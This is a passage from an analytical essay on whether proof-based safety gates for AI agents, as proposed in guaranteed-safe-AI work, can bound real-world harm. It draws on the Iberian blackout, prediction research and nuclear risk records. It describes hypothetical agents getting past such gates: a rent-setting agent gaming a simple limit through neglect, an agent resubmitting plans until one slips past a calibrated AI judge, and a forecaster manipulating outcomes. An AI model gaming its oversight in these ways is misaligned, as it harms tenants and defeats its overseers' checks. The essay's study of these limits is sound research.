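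Power and voltage in the Iberian grid began to oscillate at 12:03, and a second, slower oscillation spread across much of Europe at 12:19. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, which describes the panel's earlier factual report, reports that the operators reduced exports to France, switched in extra lines in southern Spain and changed how a direct-current link to France was running. These steps calmed the oscillations but raised the voltage. It was still within limits, and at 12:32 it was below 420 kilovolts (kV) on a grid with a nominal voltage of 400 kV.

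The collapse then took less than half a minute. At 12:32:57 a relay near Granada disconnected a transformer that was feeding 355 MW of wind and solar power into the grid. Plants in Badajoz supplying 727 MW disconnected 19 seconds later, and plants in five provinces supplying 928 MW disconnected within another two seconds. The causes of many of these disconnections are still unknown. By 12:33:21 the last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

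Each trip made the next more likely. Many of the plants had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose when they left the grid. Losing them also reduced the flow on the lines, so the lines absorbed less reactive power too. Bialek describes this as a vicious circle. A relay that disconnects a plant at high voltage protects that plant's equipment, but across the grid these relays disconnected plants that had been holding the voltage down.

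Emergency measures could not stop the blackout. When a grid has too little generation, its frequency falls, and automatic systems cut off customers to restore the balance. They did so in both Spain and Portugal. But cutting off customers also lightens the load on the lines, which can make overvoltage worse, as EPRI, an American research institute, notes in its *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026). Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review, and both have a stake in who is blamed.

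A proof about line loading would have missed all of this. A wider proof would have needed a great deal of further information:

| What the panel found | What a proof would have had to include |
|---|---|
| Lightly loaded lines raised the voltage | Reactive power on every line |
| Oscillations led operators to take steps that raised the voltage | How generators swing against one another from second to second |
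| Renewable plants kept reactive power in fixed proportion to output, whatever the voltage | The control mode of each plant, and how fast its output could change |
| Some conventional plants did not absorb reactive power as the rules required | What plants actually do |
| Staff switched shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, by hand | How long each switching operation takes |
| Many protection settings broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs | The setting of each relay, as installed |
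| Small solar units disconnected | Thousands of rooftops that the operators could not observe |

Engineers know how to model every item in the right-hand column, but they may not know the facts to put in the model. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, says its daily calculations always assume that every plant complies with the regulations. The operator has an interest in saying so, but any planner would find it hard to avoid that assumption. Digital Substation reports that at least ten of the trips did not comply. A theorem that assumed every plant follows the rules would have been valid that morning, but its premise would have been false, as in the proof about the car on ice.

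A more conservative model would have assumed that plants might disconnect earlier than the rules permit. When the Granada transformer tripped, the voltage on its 400 kV side was 417.9 kV, while Spanish rules allowed that grid to run at up to 435 kV. If any plant might disconnect at 418 kV, much of the permitted range cannot be proved safe. Operators would then have struggled to justify the steps they took against the oscillations. According to EPRI, they carried out more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning, sometimes perhaps faster than their analysis tools could follow. A gate that refused these actions would not have kept the grid safe, because the oscillations would have continued.

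ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* reports that the owners of some Spanish plants had no fault logs, so even after a year of investigation, the panel did not know why those plants had disconnected. A gate would have required this information beforehand.

Another problem is that the safety specification may miss dangerous conditions. Someone writing one for Europe's power grid might well have started with the official scale that grid operators use to classify incidents. According to the part of the panel's report reproduced on the blog gruizlegal (2026), none of the oscillations before the blackout violated any of the scale's criteria. Voltage in Spain was more than 10% too high for 16 seconds before the grid collapsed, but the scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds.

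A single event is limited evidence about grids in general, and grid operators prevent far more blackouts than they suffer. But Balkan Green Energy News reported in April 2026 that another ENTSO-E investigation had traced a blackout in North Macedonia to high voltage too.

Researchers mostly estimate the risk of blackouts. In a *Joule* study described in SMC España's *La transición hacia las energías limpias en Europa podría aumentar el riesgo* (2026), researchers simulated the European grid at several levels of carbon emissions and examined billions of events that might set off a blackout. They found that the risk could grow as emissions fall, and that spending €1.1–2.5 billion a year on stability and transmission could reduce it. Such simulations can guide investment, but they don't rule out a chain of events that nobody put into the model.

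Some of the remedies would also make proof easier. Digital Substation lists recommendations that all generators respond to voltage automatically and that 400 kV grids across Europe stay between 380 and 420 kV. Power Magazine reports that plants in Spain had to remain connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. The grid could therefore reach its own upper limit just as some of them were allowed to disconnect. A limit of 420 kV would give a barrier function for voltage a margin of at least 15 kV. But the Granada transformer tripped at 417.9 kV, below the proposed limit, because the relay was measuring the voltage on the transformer's other side. Someone would have had to inspect the relay to include that in a proof.

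## Can effects on people, markets and institutions be bounded by proof?

An engineer can learn a relay's setting by inspecting it, but no inspection shows how a tenant will respond to a higher rent or how a city council will respond to angry tenants. Suppose an AI agent sets the rents of 10,000 flats in one city and proposes to raise them all by 5%. To pass the gate, it must prove that no more than 50 households will lose their homes as a result. For that, it needs a world model that covers its tenants, rival landlords and the council, which might impose a rent cap.

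Dalrymple and colleagues accept that people may be unable to write accurate enough models of human behaviour or the economy by hand, and suggest having AI systems learn them from data instead. Sociologists have measured how well models learned from data predict people's lives.

### How well can models predict people's lives?

The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest held in 2017. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes how 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American families with a 15-year-old child: the child's school grades and perseverance, eviction, material hardship, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken job training. The data came from a long-running survey and covered 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables on each, collected between the child's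 birth and age nine. The teams received the true outcomes for half of the families to train their models, and the organisers used the other half for scoring.

They scored the predictions by R², which compares a model's squared errors with the errors from predicting the average for everyone. A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than the average scores 0. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, including eviction. A simple model with four variables, three of which described the mother at the child's birth, did almost as well. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, which suggests the choice of technique mattered little.

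An R² of 0.2 means the typical error shrinks by only about 11%, because √0.8 is about 0.89. If 10% of families are evicted, a model with an R² of 0.05 might do no more than sort families into two equal groups, with a 3% chance of eviction in one and 17% in the other, so it couldn't rule out eviction for any family.

More computing has not improved these predictions much. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...*, used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the selected model did no better than predicting the average. A few outcomes were much more predictable, such as the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). But the median gain over a single-variable model was only 0.01. The researchers used standard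 methods and half of the sample, and say newer methods might do better.

There is some evidence that outcomes in people's lives can be predicted. *Large language models predict cognition and education* used essays by people born in Britain in 1958, and its predictions were about as accurate as those from genetic data or expert assessments, or more so. That is still far from accurate enough to rule an outcome out.

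*Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024), which describes a similar contest about births in the Netherlands, lists three explanations that researchers have offered for the poor predictions: the theories of child development are incomplete or wrong, the outcomes are inherently unpredictable, or the survey had too few families. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, looked for the causes by interviewing 40 of the families. They distinguished learning error, which a better algorithm or more examples could remove, from irreducible error, which remains even if the algorithm makes the best possible use of its variables. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) points to the long gap between the data and the outcomes, during which many chance events go unrecorded. For example, data that stop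 at age nine can't include a parent's illness when the child is 13.

These results don't rule out a proof that the limit of 50 households will be met. The landlord only needs to know how many more tenants will lose their homes because of the increase, not which ones. An experiment could estimate this by raising the rent on 500 flats chosen at random and comparing them with 500 others. But that would be a test rather than a proof, and it would not show what happens when all 10,000 rents go up at once and the rest of the city reacts.

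### When people react to the policy or the forecast

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that models fitted to past behaviour can't predict the effects of a new policy, because the policy changes the behaviour. His most famous example was the Phillips curve, a pattern in which unemployment was low when inflation was high. Many economists had concluded that a government could lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation.

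In Lucas's model, sellers see the price of their own goods but not the general price level. When their price rises, they can't tell whether demand for their goods has grown, which would make it worth producing more, or whether all prices have gone up. They judge by experience. Output then exceeds its normal level by

θβ(*p* − *p*ₑ), where θ = τ²/(σ² + τ²).

Here *p* is the general price level, *p*ₑ is the level people expected, and β measures how strongly sellers respond to a better price. τ² is the variance of prices between markets, and σ² is the variance of the general price level around *p*ₑ.

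Let β, τ² and σ² all be 1, so that θ is ½. If prices turn out 2% higher than expected, output rises by 1%. An economist with data from such years might conclude that an extra 2% of inflation always raises output by 1%. But if the government adds 2% every year, people come to expect it, *p* equals *p*ₑ, and the gain disappears. If the policy also makes prices more erratic, so that σ² rises to 3, θ falls to ¼, and an unexpected 2% rise in prices raises output by only 0.5%.

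Lucas accepted that econometric models were good at short-term forecasting, but a proof requirement would need them to predict the effects of an action. He thought economists could do this only for policies that follow a fixed rule that people know and understand. A proof requirement would have the same weakness, because its models would be most reliable for routine actions under familiar rules and least reliable for new kinds of action.

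Predictions can change behaviour too. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Suppose a housing agency publishes a forecast that rents will rise by *f* per cent. Landlords raise their asking prices, tenants hurry to sign leases, and the actual rise is

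2 + 0.5*f* per cent.

Suppose rents rise by 2% when people expect no rise. If an agency publishes a forecast of 2%, they rise by 3%, and if it publishes 3%, they rise by 3.5%. Only a forecast of 4% comes true, and the forecast causes half of that rise. Someone could use data from years without a forecast to prove that rents would rise by at most 3%. The proof would be valid in its model, but publishing the 4% forecast would make its conclusion false.

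The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are impossible because forecasts change the outcomes they predict. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains how Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon answered him in 1954. They showed that if the outcome stays within a fixed range and depends continuously on the forecast, at least one public forecast will come true. On a graph of outcome against forecast, an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal.

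People's reactions to a forecast can change abruptly. Suppose drivers keep using a bridge if the forecast delay is less than 20 minutes, but take another route if it is 20 or more. If the delay on the bridge is 30 minutes when they stay and 10 when they switch, no single forecast can come true.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster who is allowed to randomize can still be right on average, even with jumps of this kind. In the bridge example, the forecaster could publish 20 half of the time and a figure just below 20 the other half. The average delay would then be 20 minutes, as forecast, although every actual delay is 10 or 30. This forecast is useless for a gate that must keep delays under 25 minutes. Perdomo also shows that forecasts can pass demanding tests of whether they are right on average and still explain none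 of the variation in outcomes. The method also needs many rounds of publishing forecasts and observing the results, which is impossible for a one-off action.

A forecaster may even lower its error by changing people's behavior instead of predicting it better. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and their formulas also apply to a bank with two groups of customers. Suppose 70% of the riskier group would default if the bank predicted 50% for both groups, and each point the bank adds to its prediction for the riskier group raises that group's real default rate by 0.2 points. If the bank keeps updating its prediction from new data, it settles at 75%, which matches the real rate. But a prediction of 83% has a smaller average squared error, because it pushes defaults up to 77% and so makes these customers more predictable. Training an AI system only to minimize this error could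 therefore favor the 83% prediction.

A proof of safety can also act as a forecast that people act on. If engineers publish a proof that a new barrier limits flood damage to 50 houses, developers may build 300 more behind it.

### Small errors that grow

Some systems are hard to predict even when nobody reacts to the prediction. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow until they dominate the outcome. A textbook example is an insect population whose size *x*, as a share of the largest possible, changes from one year to the next by the rule

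next year's *x* = 4*x*(1 − *x*).

Better measurement extends a chaotic forecast only very slowly. On average, a small error in *x* doubles every year. If someone counts the insects to within one part in a million, the forecast is worthless after about 20 years, because 2²⁰ is about a million. A count a thousand times more accurate adds only ten years.

A proof only has to limit the population, though, without forecasting it. It is easy to prove that the population *x* always stays between 0 and 1, since *x*(1 − *x*) is never more than ¼. Chaos prevents a proof only when the limit is tighter than the range the system wanders over. If a population above 0.9 would destroy the crops, nobody can prove the crops safe, because the population eventually passes 0.9 from almost any starting value.

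The long-run average may still be predictable. From almost every starting point, this population exceeds 0.9 in about a fifth of all years. For similar reasons, a forecaster can predict that July will be hotter than January in Madrid without knowing whether it will rain there on a given day next July. But a population that starts at exactly 0.75 stays there forever, so a proof about every possible start can't rely on the average.

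Totals over many people can be predictable when individual outcomes are independent, because unusually good and bad outcomes tend to offset each other. Suppose each of the 10,000 tenant households has a 0.3% chance of losing its home, independently of the others. The expected number is 30, with a standard deviation of about 5.5, so a total above 50 is very unlikely. But tenants in one city share employers and banks, so their risks are connected. If the largest employer closes and the chance rises to 1% for everyone, the expected number is 100. Even if the households were independent, we couldn't strictly prove that the total would stay below 50, because the model still allows all 10,000 to lose their homes.

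Cantrell and colleagues found modest evidence that combined measures are easier to predict. Scales that combine several survey questions, such as one that averages 11 questions about hardship, had a median R² of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for other outcomes. These scales average over questions rather than people, so the result is of little help in judging how predictable a city's total would be.

### Writing down what counts as harm

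Even with a perfect forecast, a gate needs a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. The limit "no more than 50 households lose their homes" is less precise than it looks because it applies only to losses that the rent increase causes, and it leaves out the other ways tenants can suffer.

In 2022 Joseph Halpern, who later co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, worked with Sander Beckers and Hana Chockler to propose a general definition of harm in terms of causes. Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome that is worse for them than the outcome of an alternative action, and also worse than a default level of well-being that counts as normal. The default is needed because failing to do someone a favour is usually not a harm. Without it, a landlord who didn't cut the rent would be harming every tenant.

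Suppose a tenant's well-being is 10 now and would fall to 8 after a rent increase. If the default is 10, the increase harms the tenant, and leaving the rent alone does not, even though a rent cut would raise the tenant's well-being to 12. If the default is what tenants elsewhere in the city can expect, say 7, the increase does not harm the tenant. The definition makes the disagreement clear, but someone still has to choose the default, and landlords and tenants will probably choose differently. A gate would also need a number for each person's well-being in each outcome, and a model of what would have happened otherwise.

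*Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann's 2026 thesis for the ARIA programme that Dalrymple started, suggests specifications that limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. The meaning of "doing nothing" is clear enough for a robot that can stand still, but for a landlord in a year of 5% inflation, it could mean either keeping the rent at the same number of euros or keeping its real value the same.

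Comparing people with how they would otherwise have fared is also difficult because small actions can have chaotic effects. A removal van that holds up traffic for a minute changes who meets, crashes or catches flu over the following months, and some people end up worse off than if the van had never come. If the specification forbade this, hardly any action would pass. It must therefore exclude remote effects, which means someone has to decide which effects count as remote.

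*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety each kind would provide if someone managed to write it. The right-hand column here applies these levels to the landlord's agent.

| Level | Specification | For the agent that sets rents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | It maximises income |
| 1 | Human judges evaluate the system | A panel reviews its decisions |
| 2 | Ordinary language, which an opaque AI system interprets | "Don't cause hardship", with another AI model deciding what that means |
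| 3 | Hand-written formal limits on simple properties | At most 50 eviction claims a year |
| 4 | Formal logic, with neural networks recognising human concepts | At most 50 households in hardship, as judged by a trained network |
| 5 | Definitions that AI builds from parts, all of which people audit | A definition of hardship built from checked rules about income, rent and health |
| 6 | Hand-written formal limits that cover safety comprehensively | A full definition of harm to tenants, neighbours and the housing market |
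| 7 | Everything people might want, in every context | A complete account of what makes a city good to live in |

Level 3 is routine in engineering, but problems arise when a simple limit has to stand in for a complicated aim. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In ordinary years, the number of eviction claims may track hardship quite well. But an agent trying to raise rents, and allowed to file only 50 claims, could stop repairing the lifts until 400 households move out. It would have filed no claims, so the proof that it stayed within the limit would be correct.

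Errors in the formal limits matter more when an agent searches through many plans. Suppose the limits wrongly pass one harmful plan in every 1,000. An agent that submits 10,000 profitable but harmful plans will get about ten through. This can happen without the agent intending any harm, as long as it keeps trying until something passes. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly conclude that a specification may have to be very accurate if the AI system is good at planning.

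Goodhart's law differs from performative prediction, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also stresses. The rent forecast changed the outcome even though nobody was trying to meet a target. A gate can face both problems, because people may react to its decisions while the agent looks for gaps in its rules.

An AI system could instead learn the specification from people's choices, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that even unlimited data often fit several different sets of preferences. A tenant who stays in a cold flat may like it or may be unable to afford another. Dalrymple and colleagues add that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do, and that AI could help by finding cases where two draft specifications disagree. Both points are fair, but a mistake in the specification matters more if passing the formal check gives the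 agent permission to act.

### Allowing for every possible response

Dalrymple and colleagues would prove that the limit holds for everything people might do, rather than predict what they will do, just as the travel example did with hotels. If the model includes everything people can really do, no reaction can make the proof wrong, including reactions to the proof itself.

Suppose the model allows each tenant to pay, move out or stop paying, in any combination. In the worst case, all 10,000 stop paying and the landlord evicts them, so the claim that at most 50 lose their homes is false in the model. The claim is also false if the agent leaves rents unchanged or cuts them by 5%. The gate would therefore reject every rent, and its decisions would not show which is safest.

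The designers could assume a narrower range of responses. If they assume that at most 40 tenants will stop paying or be forced out by the cost, the proof is trivial because 40 is below the limit of 50, but if they assume 60, there is no proof. The result depends entirely on this number, which comes from past data that Lucas's argument gives a reason to distrust when the policy is new.

The method is much more useful for limits on what the agent itself does. A gate can count eviction claims and block any after the fiftieth, however the tenants behave, just as the Airlock kept the family's recorded commitments within budget whatever the hotels did. The method can also prove that an agent will send no more than 1,000 letters to the city council, but it can't prove that the letters won't persuade the council to abolish rent control unless the model assumes they won't.

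Limits of this kind may be well worth having, because an agent that can send 1,000 letters will usually do less damage than one that can send ten million. But that is a judgement about the council, and a proof about the number of letters cannot support it.

### Is the world too complex to model?

Dalrymple and colleagues expect critics to say so, and answer in part that a model can include its own uncertainty. Ammann's programme wants models that handle both Bayesian uncertainty, where probabilities describe what people don't know, and Knightian uncertainty, where nobody has a sound basis for a probability. Suppose analysts can say only that between 0.1% and 2% of the landlord's tenants, or 10 to 200 households, will lose their homes. A proof has to cover the 200, so the gate refuses the increase. Including the uncertainty prevents a false proof of safety, but it doesn't help the analysts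 prove that the increase is safe. The range also covers only what the analysts thought of. If none of them considered that the council might respond with a law that drives small landlords out of business, 2% may be too low.

The programme now concentrates on software and computer-controlled physical systems, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann attributes the change to rapid AI progress and the declining likelihood of timely international agreement on gates, not to the difficulty of modelling society.

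Dalrymple and colleagues also take an AI system's ability to carry out complicated dangerous plans as evidence that good enough world models are possible. But predicting that one's own plan will succeed is much easier than bounding all its side effects. Someone who drops a match in a dry forest can be fairly sure that the forest will burn, without knowing which houses the fire will reach. A planner can choose a plan that works however others respond, correct it along the way, ignore whatever doesn't affect the goal, and keep trying. If an AI system tries to start a bank run by spreading rumours, and each rumour has an independent 30% chance of working, ten rumours give it a 97% chance of success, even if it can't predict which one will work.

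The argument supports a gate that blocks actions whose harm someone can predict. If an AI system can foresee that its plan will cause a bank run, a similar model might recognise the plan. A proof requirement is harder to meet, because the model must also be good enough to prove that harmless actions are safe. Even if an AI system can start a bank run, that gives little reason to think anyone could prove that an ordinary bank advertisement can't start one.

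Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world. If no model is accurate enough to ensure that a system meets its specification, they argue, then presumably nothing can ensure it. This may be right about certainty, but other methods can reduce harm without guaranteeing that none occurs, and they may need weaker assumptions. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without forecasting the weather, because it measures the temperature and responds. Similarly, the landlord could raise 100 rents, count the households in trouble, and stop if there were too many. That assumes that trouble shows up quickly and that the landlord can reverse the increase, but not that anyone can predict how it would affect 10,000 tenants.

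Feedback comes too late for an action that nobody can reverse, such as releasing a virus. Every method must then rely on a prediction made beforehand, so the reply that all methods need assumptions is strongest in such cases. But the available prediction may not be good enough for a proof, and it probably is not for a new virus spreading through a population that changes its behaviour in response.

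## Can a proved limit on probability replace a proof of safety?

A probability bound is a weaker requirement than a strict proof of safety. The landlord's agent can't prove that at most 50 of the 10,000 households will lose their homes, but it may be able to prove that the chance of more than 50 losses is below an agreed limit, say 0.1%. If each household has an independent 0.3% chance of losing its home, the chance of more than 50 losses is about 0.03%, which is within the limit.

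Now suppose the city's largest employer has a 1% chance of closing, which would almost certainly push the losses above 50. The chance of breaking the limit is then about 1%, more than 30 times the earlier figure, and the agent fails. Each calculation is correct for its model.

Limiting the risk of each action isn't enough, because risks add up. If a gate passes a million actions, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. The gate could keep a running total of the bounds, as the Airlock does with money, and refuse any action that would take the total over a budget. This works even if the risks are connected, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that society could set such budgets with a "societal risk curve", which states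 how often per year harm of each size may occur.

### Eleven levels of verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by the strength of the guarantee they give. The right-hand column adds a hypothetical example of each level, using software that must brake for pedestrians.

| Level | Verifier | For the braking software |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee | The maker trusts its engineers |
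| 1 | Ad hoc tests | Engineers try the car on a few streets |
| 2 | A standard set of tests | Every maker runs the same 500 scenarios |
| 3 | Test templates with random details | A simulator varies the weather and the pedestrian's speed |
| 4 | Black-box fuzzing, which chooses new inputs in response to earlier outputs | A tool finds a case of late braking and tries variations on it |
| 5 | White-box fuzzing, which also uses the system's internal states | The tool also looks for scenarios that activate rarely used parts of the network |
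| 6 | Probabilistic inference that would cover every input if it ran forever | The tool keeps sampling from all possible scenarios |
| 7 | Levels 5 and 6 combined | It starts with the most suspicious scenarios but would eventually reach the rest |
| 8 | Level 7, plus a formula for what a finite run has left uncovered | After a week, the tool reports that 2% of the scenarios remain |
| 9 | A sound bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero | A proof that the car hits someone on at most one trip in a million |
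| 10 | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check | The same proof in ten pages |

In their view, only levels 8, 9 and 10 count as strong guarantees. Level 9 is enough for formal proofs, because people need to understand only the proof checker, which can be a few hundred lines of code.

The ranking covers only the verifier, so a level 9 proof may still rely on a level 1 world model, an opaque simulator.

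### When the model or the analysis is wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues' formula for model error, (1 − ε)^*n*, gives a guarantee of only about 37% when ε is 0.001 and *n* is 1,000 steps. For a 99% guarantee over the same number of steps, ε would have to be about 0.00001.

The formula also assumes that the chance of an error stays at or below ε at every step, given that the model has been right so far. If analysts know only the overall chance of an error at each step, they can guarantee only that the model has at least a 1 − *n*ε chance of being right throughout, which here is zero. But if errors cluster so completely that the model is either right at every step or wrong at every step, that chance is 99.9%.

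Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues. For a period of ten steps, the guarantee is 99%. But a hundred such periods make 1,000 steps, and the guarantee for all of them is still 37% unless someone finds and corrects the model's errors between periods.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what happens if the whole analysis contains a mistake. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the condition that the analysis is sound. Then

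P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

A risk report supplies only P(*X* | *A*), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is right. If that figure is 10⁻⁹, the argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would mean a 1% chance of catastrophe, the total risk is about 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻², or roughly 10⁻⁵. This is 10,000 times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. A better calculation that lowered the reported figure to 10⁻¹² would barely change the total. Ord and colleagues assume in their example a risk of only one in 1,000 if the argument is flawed, and still get about 10⁻⁶.

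A one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Experts make serious mistakes even when they know the stakes are high. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, the designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The bomb yielded 15 megatons because they had left out the contribution of one kind of lithium.

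Particle colliders provide a closer parallel to a proof of safety. Physicists had to consider whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One influential analysis put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step has a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere is about 0.3%. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the reasoning, which had overlooked that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety because nobody would be around to observe the alternative. The error had gone unnoticed in an argument on which a great deal depended, although their corrected estimate of the risk was lower still, below 10⁻¹² per year, and so did not suggest that the collider was dangerous.

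*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist at an Oxford conference said the risk from black holes at the Large Hadron Collider was below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small.

Ord and colleagues divide the possible errors into those of theory, model and calculation. A proof checker helps with calculation. Suppose the theory is adequate with probability 0.9999, the model is adequate with probability 0.999 if the theory is, and the calculation is correct with probability 0.999. The chance of at least one flaw is then about 0.21%. A proof checker that made the calculation certain would lower that chance to 0.11%. Any further reduction would have to come from better knowledge of the physics, biology or other subject the model describes.

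A mistake could make the true risk lower or higher than reported, but a reported risk of 10⁻⁹ can fall by at most 10⁻⁹, while it could rise by far more. Adding a second argument can help much more than refining the first. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 10⁻⁶, and the total risk in the example above would be about 10⁻⁸ instead of 10⁻⁵. This depends on the two arguments not sharing a mistake, which is hard to establish if the same specialists wrote both.

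### What testing can supply

The proof also needs starting numbers, such as how often a component fails or a model errs, and these usually come from tests. If a system passes *n* independent trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. The rule follows because the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the failure rate. This is close to e^(−*pn*), which falls to 5% when *pn* reaches 3. So 3,000 trials without a failure are enough to claim that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that a world model errs at most once in 100,000 steps would take about 300,000 correct steps in a row.

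Designers may want a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour for software that lives depend on. Testing for that rate would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years, by the rule of three. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the test to 34 years, but nobody could change the software during that time.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), written at NASA, considers an even stricter target, a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A single copy of a program that just met this target would run for over a million years, on average, before failing. The paper also examines whether engineers could extrapolate from the way failures become rarer as programmers remove bugs. Even if the trend in six test programs continued perfectly, finding the last bug that had to be removed to meet the target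 would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Redundancy can greatly lower the limit on the probability of failure if the components fail independently. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two components fail independently, each at most once in *n* uses, both fail together at most once in *n*² uses. They suggest that this might apply to several AI models that look for malicious inputs. But Butler and Finelli show why tests can't justify the assumption of independence. Suppose each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions are independent, two fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it, and the estimate would be wrong by a factor of 1,000.

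John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs to test whether the versions failed independently. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult, and AI models with similar training data may well miss the same attacks.

In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can claim on scientific grounds "relatively modest". Industry has accepted this to some extent. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability by probabilistic testing.

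Systems that make few decisions are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could be enough to meet their target. An agent that makes one large payment a month might qualify. But nobody can run years of payments through real banks in 16 days, so the tests would need a simulated bank, and we would also have to assume that the simulation is accurate.

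Statistical calibration can still give a gate a useful guarantee when a moderate limit on the chance of passing an unsafe action is enough. Suppose an AI judge gives every proposed action a danger score, and the designers have collected 999 known unsafe actions. They set the cut-off at the tenth-lowest score in this collection and block every action that scores at or above it. If a new unsafe action comes from the same source as the collection, its chance of passing is at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%. The lowest limit they can certify with this many examples is one in 1,000. To certify a lower one, they would have to collect more examples or block everything.

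Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, finds that guarantees of this kind can fail for AI agents once the gate is in use. When the gate blocks an agent's first plan, the agent proposes another, which it might never have tried without the gate. These new proposals don't come from the same source as the collection, so the 1% may not apply to them. Ray shows that the designers then need either a model of how the agent responds to the gate or new tests with the gate running.

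### Nuclear predictions and the accident record

Nuclear engineers have been calculating small probabilities for decades, so their record is a good test. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) describes their usual method, probabilistic safety analysis, which works from the bottom up. Analysts define the ways a plant could fail and assign each a probability and an amount of damage.

Suppose a nuclear plant loses outside power once every 20 years, its emergency generators fail to start one time in 1,000, and the staff fail to restore power in time one time in ten. Multiplying these figures gives 5 × 10⁻⁶ core-damage accidents a year. The multiplication is correct only if each figure still holds after the earlier failures. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power, and the tsunami it caused flooded the generators.

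*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core-damage events in about 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, depending on whether the three damaged cores at Fukushima count as one event. That is one event every 2,000 to 5,000 reactor-years. Assessments of Japanese reactors restarted since Fukushima mostly put the risk of core damage between one in 100,000 and one in a million per year. If every reactor had carried a risk of one in 100,000 per year, the chance of three or more events in 15,000 reactor-years would have been about one in 2,000.

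This comparison is rough, because the restarted reactors have better protection than many older ones. A few accidents are also not enough to distinguish between all the possible rates. If the true risk had been one in 10,000 per year, there would still have been about a 19% chance of three or more accidents.

Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, made a fuller comparison using Bayesian statistics, which update probabilities from evidence. Raju concluded that the accident record rules out the industry's predictions with very high confidence, even under different assumptions about safety standards. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* finds that analysts underestimate the frequency of nuclear events costing over a billion dollars by a factor of about 100.

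Some nuclear experts reply that every reactor is different, so past accidents can't establish the risk of a particular plant. That is a fair objection to the statistics, but it doesn't make the calculated figure more accurate. The method is still useful for other purposes. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, call it an important tool for supporting decisions. If an analysis finds that one flood could disable every generator, that is a good reason to move a generator uphill, even if the estimate of the flood's probability is poor. But a gate that compared the total probability with a limit of one in a million would depend on the part of the analysis with the worst record.

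### A bound that covers many theories

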